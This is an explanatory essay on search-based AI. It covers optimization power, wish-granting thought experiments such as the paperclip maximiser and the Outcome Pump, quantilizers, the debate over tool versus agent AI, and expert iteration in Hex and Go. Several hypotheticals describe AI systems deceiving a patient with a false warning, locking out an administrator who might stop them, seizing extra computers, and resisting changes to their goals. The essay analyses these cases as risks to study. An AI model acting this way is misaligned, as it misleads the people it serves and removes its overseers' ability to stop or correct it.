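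A more serious objection is that the measure leaves out effort. One commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if nobody counts the time or resources used, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which always gets the highest possible score because it examines every candidate. Newell and Simon would have considered that program the least intelligent of all.

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a defender of the measure replied that time counts indirectly. If an AI has a year to act before someone destroys it and spends the year searching, it achieves nothing and scores zero. This argument works for a machine with a deadline, but it does not help to compare algorithms in general. Another commenter compared subtraction with finding true-or-false values that satisfy a complicated logical formula. A random guess can have the same chance of success in both cases, so a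 solution to either gets the same number of bits. Yet subtraction is easy, and nobody knows a fast method for every problem of the second kind.

Yudkowsky had already answered this in the first post, where he suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Suppose two programs both find the single best of 1,048,576 candidates, which is worth 20 bits of optimization power. One examines every candidate and the other examines 100. The second program gets 0.2 bits per candidate examined, roughly 10,000 times as many as the first.

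Dividing by the resources used accounts for the efficiency that Newell and Simon cared about, but the ratio cannot replace the original score. A program that accepts the first random candidate it examines gets about 1.4 bits on average, which is more per candidate than either search, but it usually finds something mediocre. A useful comparison needs both numbers, or a fixed budget. Yudkowsky did not specify a unit for resources or expect anyone to calculate exact values outside small, formal problems. He offered the measure as an ideal to approximate, like expected utility.

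By 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky was defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from Deep Blue, which could only play chess, and from beavers, which build dams but not hives. He also cited Omohundro for the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources and greater capability.

The same paper treats the cost of search as a possible reason why machines might not improve themselves explosively. If search spaces grow exponentially, each gain in ability could require many times more computation than the last, and self-improvement would soon become very slow. Chess supports this to some extent, since exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in playing strength. Yudkowsky replied that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, and that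 human ancestors had gained a great deal of intelligence without exponentially more evolution. He thought rapid self-improvement was likely, but presented the rate of return on extra computation as an open problem.

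## Thought experiments about unlimited search over outcomes

Several well-known thought experiments about AI risk imagine a machine that can consider any way of reaching a goal and ignores everything the goal leaves out. In these experiments, someone asks for something harmless, such as a mathematical proof, and the machine provides it in a way no person would have considered. The idea began before AIXI, with stories about wishes.

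### Wishes that come true

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, compared automatic machines to the magic in folk tales. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he recalled Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house because he does not know how to stop it. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine that acts too fast to interrupt should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

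In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that a machine has killed their son and that the company will pay them £200 in compensation. Wiener expected learning machines to carry out instructions just as literally. If programmers set one to win a war game, and their definition of victory does not require their own side to survive, it will pursue victory even if doing so destroys that side.

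Marvin Minsky's epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (1984) connects these stories more closely with search. Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected people to stop writing programs step by step and instead state their intentions, leaving other programs to find the means. He warned that the more methods people left open, the more they exposed themselves to accidents, which they might not notice until it was too late to turn back.

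Minsky also doubted that people have clear wishes to state. He considered it self-deception to think "I know what I would like to happen" and blame any difficulty on expressing it, because people's wishes are mixed and they are often ambivalent. If he was right, a better language for describing goals would solve only part of the problem.

### The machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis

In the example most often credited to Minsky, which does not appear in that epilogue, people ask an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the task. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* attributes the example to him. A glossary entry, *riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, says only that it possibly originates with him in slightly different words. One of his doctoral students recalled a conversation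 from around 1990 in which Minsky made the same point about a machine trying to play perfect chess, so the idea is probably his, though the choice of the Riemann hypothesis may not be.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) contains an early printed version, in which an AI seeking a proof turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and exterminates humanity along the way. In one of the two ways Yudkowsky described this happening, the AI cares about people and wants the proof only because somebody asked for it. Destroying the solar system is then a mistake by the AI's own standards, since it kills the person who asked. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely because an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm. Even a simple check of how many grams of matter an action affects would show that the consequences needed careful examination. He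 also expected such mistakes to appear first in the laboratory, in harmless forms.

In the other version, the programmers make the proof the AI's only goal. Yudkowsky thought this would take extraordinary recklessness. A person who asks for a proof also wants someone to be alive to read it, and doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people, but the AI's goal includes neither of these limits. The extra computers may barely improve the chance of success, but an AI that values nothing else has no reason to give up even a tiny gain.

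Suppose the AI already has a 99.9999 per cent chance of finding a proof, and converting the solar system would raise this to 99.99999 per cent. If the proof is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, converting the solar system adds only 0.0000009 to the expected utility, but a maximiser would still do it. If its utility function subtracted one millionth for killing everyone, it would leave the solar system alone. The disaster therefore happens only if the utility function gives people almost no weight, which is more likely if the programmers forgot to include them than if they slightly misjudged how much people matter.

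### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field. Its only goal could be, for example, to make as many paperclips as possible. He suggested that a well-meaning team might create such a machine by making a big mistake when designing its goals, and that it would then turn first the Earth and later growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

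Bostrom anticipated Omohundro's argument that a machine will protect its goal, and expected the machine in the thought experiment to resist any attempt to change its goal. He limited this argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal, and noted that people may not have one. He also thought the argument was a good reason to give a superintelligence such a goal, because a friendly machine would then stay friendly.

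Paperclips are harder to outweigh than a proof, because a proof is worth the same however much matter the AI uses to find it, but more matter makes more paperclips. Suppose the AI could turn all of the Earth's roughly 6 × 10^27 grams into one-gram paperclips, and the designers had valued each human life at a billion paperclips. Eight billion lives would then be worth 8 × 10^18 paperclips, and converting the Earth would still produce about 750 million times that value. The designers would have to include people in the utility function and also give them roughly the right weight.

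Asking for a fixed number of paperclips does not help much if the machine still maximises its chance of success. *Superintelligence 12*, which summarises a chapter of Bostrom's later book, describes an AI whose only goal is to make ten. The AI always gains a little by becoming more certain that there are ten, just as the delivery robot preferred a 96.1 per cent chance of success to 96 per cent.

### The Outcome Pump

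In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky described the Outcome Pump, a wish-granting device with no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner specifies heads and flips a coin, he sees heads, because the device resets time whenever the coin lands tails.

The owner can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. Suppose he chooses 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails. Only one in 100 of the futures with heads survives, compared with 99 in 100 of those with tails, so the odds change from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. For any two outcomes A and B:

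new odds of A against B = old odds × (1 − reset probability of A) / (1 − reset probability of B)

Statisticians call the same procedure rejection sampling. They draw candidates at random and keep each one with a probability that depends on its score.

In Yudkowsky's story, the owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. Events unfold as follows:

1. The Pump does not understand English, so he holds up a photograph of his mother, and its scanners find the matching body.
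2. He makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. Distance is his proxy for rescue.
3. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. Her distance from the centre is large and increasing, so this future scores very well.
4. The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and it resets nearly every future in which the owner presses the button. He reaches for it, but a burning beam falls and crushes him first.

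Yudkowsky then considers a patch in which the owner makes a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume, which rules out the explosion. His mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. This outcome still gets her out of the building, and the patch does not exclude it.

The explosion is far from the highest-scoring future. Yudkowsky points out that a nuclear weapon would move her further, and that a more powerful device might throw her out of the solar system. But the Pump makes high-scoring futures more likely than they would otherwise be, rather than strictly maximising the score, and it breaks down if the owner asks for something too improbable.

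Suppose that, without the Pump, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a passer-by will carry the mother 30 metres to safety, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion will throw her 100 metres. If the Pump is ten times as likely to keep a future in which she ends up 100 metres away as one in which she ends up 30 metres away, the passer-by is still ten times as likely as the explosion. If it is 1,000 times as likely to keep the 100-metre future, the explosion is ten times as likely as the passer-by. Distance is an equally bad proxy in both cases, but it causes a disaster only when the Pump favours it strongly enough.

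Yudkowsky thinks "get my mother out of the building" sounds safe because people never consider plans they would find appalling. He gives the example of some early biologists who believed that selection among groups for small populations would lead individuals to restrain their breeding. When researchers imposed this kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have chosen themselves.

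Yudkowsky also explains why further patches will not make the wish safe. The owner wants his mother to be healthy as well as alive, and would rather a firefighter led her out than a monster seized her. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather avoid it. Each patch records one such judgement, and there are too many possible futures to record every judgement. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality, which would take a large but finite amount of information to describe.

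Replacing distance with a moral theory may not be enough either. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes a genie that will impose any consistent set of moral principles on the universe, exactly as stated. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience. A machine that tries to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everyone. Moral theories are much better proxies than distance from a building, but philosophers developed them for choices between ordinary human actions.

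### What the stories have in common

Like a search program, each of these machines has a set of candidates, a score, a way of choosing, and a generator that may or may not filter what it produces.

| Story | Candidates | Score | Choice | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey's paw | any event that brings the couple £200 | £200 or not | unexplained | none |
| Riemann machine | anything that might help to find a proof | probability of a proof | the highest score | none |
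| Paperclip maximiser | anything a superintelligence could do | number of paperclips | the highest score | none |
| Outcome Pump | every physically possible future | distance from the building | at random, in favour of high scores | rejects very improbable futures |

The Outcome Pump differs from problem solving with the selective generators that Newell and Simon recommended mainly in how it filters options. A firefighter's training and habits act as a selective filter, so a relative can shout "get her out!" without spelling out a moral theory. The Outcome Pump filters out only futures that are too improbable, and a gas explosion in a burning building is probable enough to remain.

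The monkey's paw has only a pass-or-fail goal, so a bad outcome does not require maximisation. Jacobs's paw seems to choose a cruel way of granting the wish, but an unlucky choice could have the same result. Maximisation can make an otherwise rare disaster likely, even without malice or bad luck.

### How more search finds rare disasters

Suppose one candidate in a million is catastrophic, and the proxy gives it a higher score than any acceptable candidate. A program examines N random candidates and picks the one with the highest score. It picks a catastrophe whenever it has examined at least one, so the probability is

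1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

| Candidates examined | Probability of picking a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.99995 |

The goal, the proxy and the candidates are the same in every row. An engineer who tested the program with 100 candidates at a time would probably see thousands of good results, then get a disaster more than half the time after moving it to a faster computer. In Yudkowsky's terms, examining a million candidates instead of 100 raises the optimization power from roughly 7 bits to 20.

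A satisficing program has less of this problem. Suppose one candidate in ten passes its test, including all the catastrophic ones. The first candidate to pass is then catastrophic with probability 0.000001 / 0.1, or one in 100,000, no matter how fast the computer is. The risk is this low only because the test is easy to pass. If only one candidate in 100,000 passes, the probability rises to one in ten, so a satisficer with a very strict test is nearly as risky as a maximiser.

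The calculation also assumes that catastrophes get the highest scores. Suppose instead that one acceptable candidate in every thousand scores higher than any catastrophe. The probability of disaster then peaks at about 0.0004, when the program examines around a thousand candidates. At 10,000 it is below one in two million, because the program has almost certainly found an acceptable candidate with a higher score. More search is dangerous only when the proxy is wrong about the highest-scoring candidates, not when it is wrong only about those in the middle of the scale.

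If the generator instead never proposes catastrophic candidates, the probability of catastrophe is zero in every row of the table, even though the proxy would still give a catastrophe the highest score. An imperfect filter helps only while the amount of search is limited. Removing 99.9 per cent of the catastrophes reduces their frequency from one in a million to about one in a billion. The best of a million candidates is then catastrophic with probability 0.001, but the best of a billion is catastrophic with probability 0.63 again.

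### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to limit the selection in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by their probabilities in the trusted distribution. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1 per cent.

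Taylor proved that this limits the expected cost of any harm, even one that the designers have not thought of:

expected cost of the quantilizer's action ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of an action from the trusted distribution

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer discards 99 per cent of the distribution and multiplies the probability of everything else by 100. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely, so no expected cost can increase more than a hundredfold. If actions from the trusted distribution cause £2 of damage on average, the quantilizer causes at most £200 on average. The bound applies only to costs that are never negative, because otherwise the savings from some actions could offset the damage from others in the average.

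If one trusted action in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks a catastrophe with a probability of at most 0.0001. The same bound applies to choosing the best of 100 random candidates. But best-of-N selection becomes more dangerous if a faster computer examines more candidates, while a quantilizer's bound stays the same however thoroughly it searches. The quantilizer also gets slightly better results for the same bound, because its choice is on average at the midpoint of the top 1 per cent, while the best of 100 is on average just inside the top 1 per cent. No other way of choosing can guarantee the same bound against unknown costs and achieve a higher expected utility.

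The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one in 10,000 of the actions drawn from it is catastrophic, the risk with q = 0.01 can be as high as 1 per cent. The guarantee also covers only a single decision. A quantilizer that makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 0.01 per cent risk of catastrophe, has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. Designers can reduce this risk by applying the method once to a complete plan, but they then need a trusted distribution of complete plans.

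The most serious limit of quantilizers is that their safety guarantee weakens as they are made more capable. Suppose a task needs a plan that people would come up with only once in a billion attempts. To select such plans, q has to be about one in a billion, and expected harm can then increase a billionfold. If one in a million actions is catastrophic, every plan the quantilizer chooses from could be catastrophic. Quantilizers are therefore reasonable for doing familiar tasks somewhat better than people do, but they offer little protection in the cases Bostrom had in mind, where a machine finds plans far beyond human ability.

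### What if the machine understands the wish?

The Outcome Pump's owner had to describe a rescue using a photograph and a distance, but today he could ask a language model whether a scene shows a successful rescue. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this undercuts part of the older case for AI risk. He said that writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had presented it as very hard to specify a function that scores outcomes as people would. GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, could already judge ordinary outcomes about as well as a typical person. Programmers could also use its judgements directly, so the knowledge was not just hidden inside the model.

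Barnett claimed that one part of the problem of making AI safe had turned out to be easier than MIRI's writers had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 had solved the whole problem, or that these writers had expected AI to misunderstand people.

Yudkowsky replied that putting human values into an AI's predictions is different from putting them into its preferences, and that MIRI had always been concerned with preferences. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the story is about the complexity of human values, which matters because it affects how much a superintelligence would have to want. He also pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI, and that he was making no claim in the story about what a superintelligence could understand or predict. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had summarised the distinction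 in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

The early texts mostly support Yudkowsky's account of what he and others expected machines to understand. In 2001 he argued that an AI able to rebuild the solar system would notice that doing so was harmful. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind their request, which would reduce the danger of a badly worded goal. But Barnett's reading also has some basis. In 2012 *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* compared a superintelligent machine to a genie that recognises only precise specifications of values. A reader could fairly conclude that writing the specification was a large part of the difficulty.

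Barnett's point is strong when applied to the Pump itself. If the reset probability depended on a language model's judgement of the whole scene, the explosion and the fall from the window would both score badly without the owner having to list them. The model supplies a large share of the judgements that Yudkowsky thought no list of patches could capture.

But a model that judges ordinary futures well may still misjudge those it scores highest. Suppose it seriously misjudges one future in a million and scores it above any real rescue. The earlier table then applies unchanged, and a search through ten million futures will almost certainly end in that mistake. It is safer to ask the model for a yes-or-no verdict on each future and choose at random among those it approves. If one future in 1,000 is a real rescue that the model approves, and one in a million is a disaster that it approves by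 mistake, the choice will be a disaster about one time in 1,000.

People who share Barnett's optimism also point out that engineers already train language models and robots to carry out everyday requests sensibly, without first writing down a complete morality. Their critics answer that this works because people can check the results, and may stop working once machines make plans too complicated for anyone to check. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by trying the same training methods on increasingly capable systems and seeing whether the methods begin to fail before the systems become dangerous.

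## Whether a planner that only reports plans is safe

A phone's route planner searches for a good route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky argued that very intelligent machines could work the same way and would be much safer than machines that carry out their own plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom disagreed. All three assumed that such a machine would search through possible plans, and argued about what else would make it dangerous.

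### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He declined to recommend it, partly because its writers seemed to take for granted that an advanced AI would be an agent. He pointed out that Omohundro's paper on AI drives defines an AI as something that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them.

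Karnofsky called his alternative a tool. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool describes it, its likely effects and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky thought it likely that considering and scoring actions are separate from carrying them out. If so, programmers can leave out the code that acts.

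He had sketched such a program in a phone conversation with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, which they published as an edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). It works like this:

1. Turn the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from the data.
3. Score the outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best so far.
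4. When no actions are left, report the best one.

A planner that only reports plans still searches for the plan with the best outcome, but it displays that plan instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky accepted that such a tool might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first. But he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception, because the program contains no instruction to make anything happen.

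One objection was that a planner may need more data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool would treat its existing data as fixed and report if more would help. Others objected that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of AI safety, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

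### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky had already answered a simpler version of the idea. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group, he argued that a machine needs goals even to answer questions, because it has to decide what to find out and how to think. Karnofsky found this vague. Ordinary software also picks one answer out of many without anyone worrying about its goals.

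In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky said that Karnofsky's sketch relied on four things nobody had explained: how the program determines what the user wants, how it predicts outcomes, how it searches, and how it explains its answer.

The search cannot examine every action, although the sketch implies that it does. Yudkowsky noted that a programmer would build a route planner with A* or a faster approximation, and most problems have far more options than a road map. The plan shown to the user would therefore depend on which plans the search could reach, as well as on what the user asked for.

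Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to show how much work a search might involve. He said it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new software, since nobody can find such short solutions unaided. He argued that a planner able to outdo humanity on such problems would also have to do original research and write its own programs. Karnofsky's four steps describe very little of what such a machine would be doing.

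A planner's answer is also difficult to explain. The full explanation for a move Deep Blue recommends is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner outputs a DNA sequence that is supposed to produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm the reasoning, but they could still make the protein and test it in a laboratory before giving it to a patient.

Karnofsky replied that engineers regularly build clear displays for software that works nothing like a human mind. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways to see why it made its predictions, because they had to keep improving it. Neither man offered evidence about what the builders could see.

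### Scoring the plan or scoring the report

The reply is more persuasive when designers also want users to understand the plan or follow it. The program must then predict how people will react to its report. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells her that she will inevitably die soon because it predicts that she will kill herself when she reads this, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

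A comment on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion page about this part of his post, identifies the design choice behind such cases. The program can predict what would happen if people carried out the plan, or what would happen if it displayed the plan. Suppose patients recover only if they follow the treatment on the screen:

| What the screen shows | Recover if they follow it | Follow it | Recover if the program displays it |
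|---|---|---|---|
| A strict diet | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| A pill | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The diet, with a false warning that nothing else works | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |

A program that scores its advice as if patients will follow it recommends the diet, because adding the false warning would leave the score at 90 per cent. A program that scores the effect of displaying its advice chooses the warning.

Designers could easily prefer the program that scores the display. If it could show only honest advice, it would choose the pill, which would cure more than twice as many people as the diet. Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone holds for a program that scores only the plan, but his sketch does not rule out one that scores the display.

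### Bostrom's argument about search

Scoring only the plan does not make the plan safe. Bostrom discusses this problem in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), "Oracles, Genies, Sovereigns, Tools". An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out one command at a time, and a sovereign pursues broad aims without waiting for instructions.

Bostrom's argument about tools starts with how people write software. Programmers can write out every step of a task they understand. If nobody knows how to do the task, they can define success and have the machine use heuristics to search for a solution. In the extreme case, the machine "would keep searching until it found a solution that satisfied the success criterion".

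This is very close to Newell and Simon's account of problem solving, including the rule of stopping at the first candidate that passes the test. On Bostrom's account, even a machine that stops at its first success instead of maximising will turn the Earth into paperclips if that plan comes up first. As with any satisficer, the risk depends on how many of the passing candidates are harmful and how soon the heuristics lead to them, and Bostrom estimates neither.

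He describes two ways for a tool to cause harm. A user may follow a harmful plan without noticing what is wrong with it, with the same result as if the machine had acted. The search itself can also do damage. A sophisticated program might plan its own search, deciding what to examine first and how to use its computers, and that plan could begin with "the acquisition of additional computational resources and the elimination of potential interrupters". The program would take these steps before reporting anything, so the user would have no chance to reject them.

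Bostrom's evidence that searches find unexpected solutions includes an experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits. The program had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. It could not use a capacitor, which engineers considered indispensable. The researchers at first thought the resulting design should not work, but then found that it used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, which it amplified.

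Even a simple search can find a solution that its designers never considered. But the program in this experiment tested its designs on real hardware, in a room full of radio signals. A planner that tests its candidates in a model can find a solution that relies on radio waves only if the model includes them.

Bostrom thought a machine would probably need a model of the world about as rich as an ordinary adult's before it could conceive of a plan to take over. He also thought the combinatorial explosion would prevent people from reaching that point just by adding computing power to existing methods. His argument therefore depends on both a powerful search and a broad model, and a planner can have one without the other.

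### A road map and an office

A planner with unlimited computing power but only the map of five towns from the A* example would still return the 9-mile route through C, because the map contains only three routes from S to G. It could not plan to mislead the driver or take over another computer, because the map contains no drivers or computers.

The route may still be harmful, because the map may leave out a flood, just as the robot's planner left out the vase in the doorway. Displaying the route helps a lot, because a driver who sees the flood can turn back. A self-driving car that followed the route without checking the road would drive into the water. Karnofsky's distinction between displaying a plan and carrying it out therefore matters a great deal for a planner like this.

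Now imagine a planner that schedules deliveries, with a model that includes the office staff and the computer it runs on. It has to find a schedule by six o'clock, and it begins by choosing how to search:

| How it runs the search | Chance of finding a schedule in time |
|---|---|
| On its own computer | 70% |
| On every idle computer in the office | 90% |
| On every idle computer, after locking out the administrator who might stop it | 95% |

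If the scheduling program picks the option most likely to succeed and can act on it, it locks out the administrator. It then displays an ordinary schedule at six o'clock. The staff can check every delivery and find nothing wrong, because the harm happened while the program was searching for a plan.

The designers could prevent this by letting the program choose which schedules to examine but giving it no way to use other computers. Karnofsky's fixed data set is a similar restriction. Such limits are sensible, but they work only if the designers have thought of every way around them. The researchers who withheld the capacitor had not thought to exclude radio signals, which their program used to meet its goal.

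A broad model also makes the display less useful as a safeguard. Drivers often know things that a road map omits, but the user of a planner with a very broad model may know much less than the model contains. The planner therefore has to summarise, and *Superintelligence 15* points out that a summary helps only if the planner recognises that a feature of the plan might bother people, and so mentions it, but is unsure whether they would object. If the planner is wrong about what people want and has no sign of the error, the summary may omit what they needed to see.

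People can still make good use of answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Bostrom's example is a mathematical proof, which a simple program can verify even if nobody trusts the machine that wrote it. The Lean program did this for GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs about planning heuristics, but there is no equivalent test for a plan to reorganise a hospital.

Bostrom's argument therefore depends more on the breadth of the model than on the strength of the search. In the treatment example, a search through just three messages to a patient produced a plan to deceive someone, which even an unlimited search of a road map cannot do. A stronger search makes harmful plans easier to find once the model can represent them.

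This is a reason to prefer many narrow systems to one general planner. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of general intelligence as a collection of AI services. He objected that earlier studies had pictured superintelligence as a single rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. Bostrom had already argued that narrow software might not be enough, because the economy contains so many changing tasks that people will want systems that can learn new ones by themselves.

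People also have ordinary reasons to stop checking plans. Yudkowsky pointed out that a car corrects a skid without waiting for the driver's approval. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said he routinely starts with a program that answers a question, then lets it act with as little human input as possible once its answers are reliable. He added that the results still surprised him even after long experience.

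### Can people predict what a search will do?

A commenter in another session of the reading group argued that tools are safer because people can see how they work. His example was a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of rules, as in a Sudoku puzzle. Someone who pauses it halfway can predict exactly what it will do next, even though she cannot predict the solution. If the solver is trying a 4 in one square, it will move on to another square or try a different number, rather than start looking for more computers.

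If the search procedure is fixed, this is a good answer to Bostrom's worry about what a search might do while it is running, but it does not make the solution safe. A solver that plans a patient's medicines could satisfy every rule it was given and still recommend a fatal combination because someone left out the rule that forbids it.

The commenter also excluded searches that rely on neural networks, and he was right to. Someone who pauses a neural network can predict its next multiplication, but that does not tell them what it will recommend or why. The solver is reassuring because someone who pauses it can also see that every possible step only fills in or clears a square.

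Yudkowsky's argument about Rubik's Cube suggests that the most capable planners will not be this simple, because they will write new programs as they work. Deep Blue is a partial counterexample. It beat the world chess champion with a search procedure its engineers had written in advance, but it modeled only a chessboard.

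## Expert iteration: training a network on the results of search

Expert iteration is a training method in which a neural network and a tree search improve each other in turn. The network guides the search towards promising moves, and the search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then learns to choose those moves directly. This step is called distillation, which means training a network to directly produce the answers that a slower process found. After training, the network can choose moves without the search.

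### The loop in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the method for Hex, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. They called the search the expert and the network the apprentice. Their program repeats four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, and the program collects positions from these games.
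2. The expert searches from each position and records how much of its effort went to each move.
3. The training program fits a new apprentice to these records.
4. The new apprentice guides the search, which makes a stronger expert.

Ordinary imitation ends with step 3, so the learner seldom becomes much better than its teacher. Step 4 improves the teacher.

The first expert was a search program that was given only the rules of Hex and ran 10,000 simulations for each move. A network trained on 400,000 of its choices won 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search, and the guided version won 97 per cent of its games against the original. Using the network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little, because doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave it a win rate of only 56 per cent against the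 undoubled version. Newell and Simon had argued that choosing well what to try next matters more than trying more, and in Hex it mattered much more.

Later in training, networks playing without search comfortably beat searches from earlier rounds. The final program, with search, won 75 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 simulations. MoHex had dominated computer Hex since 2009, but the games were played on a small board, and a newer, considerably stronger version of MoHex was unavailable for testing.

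### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

The search in this loop is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds that position, estimates who is winning, and uses the estimate to update the average for every move along the path. Early versions made the estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game, while later ones use a network.

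At each position on the way down, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried this move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
- P is the prior, the probability that the network gives the move before any search.
- N is the number of simulations that have already chosen a move from this position, and n is the number that chose this particular move.
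- c is a constant. A larger c makes the program explore more.

The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves to which the network assigns a high prior or which the search has rarely visited. The bonus shrinks as n grows, so a move with a high prior soon needs good results to get more visits.

Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To keep the sums simple, let c be 1 and let every simulation of A return 0.20, every simulation of B 0.40, and every simulation of C 0.26. An untried move has a Q of 0. The search starts with A, the network's favourite, and then proceeds as follows:

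| Simulations so far | Visits to A, B, C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.35 | B |
| 8 | 3, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 | C |
| 100 | 20, 70, 10 | 0.438 | 0.442 | 0.442 | B, narrowly |

The search has overruled the network. If it stops after 100 simulations, the program plays B, the move with the most visits.

### One training update

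Dividing the visits by 100 gives the training target: 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C. The usual measure of how badly the network matches it is the cross-entropy loss, which multiplies each target by the natural logarithm of the network's probability, adds the results and reverses the sign:

before: −(0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) = 1.14

after a perfect match: −(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

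The loss cannot fall below 0.80, because the target is spread over three moves. A single step of gradient descent would not reach 0.80 either, since the same parameters are also used for every other position. But if training brings the loss close to 0.80, B will have a prior of about 0.7 the next time this position comes up. The search will then try B from the start and have more simulations left to examine the replies to it.

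A simpler target would give B a probability of 1 and treat A and C as equally wrong. Anthony and colleagues trained a network on each kind of target. The two networks predicted the search's chosen move about equally often, but the one trained on visit counts was about 50 Elo rating points stronger, a lead that corresponds to winning about 57 per cent of games. Visit counts help because they show when two moves are nearly equally good, so the network is penalised less in training for confusing them.

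### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind independently applied the same loop to Go. Its earlier program AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by imitating human experts. AlphaGo Zero started from random play with only the rules, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain. One network produces both the priors and an estimate, v, of who will win. The loss is

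(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + k‖θ‖²

The first term compares the estimate with the result of the game, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities, π, and the network's, p. The last term penalizes large parameters, θ, and k sets the strength of the penalty.

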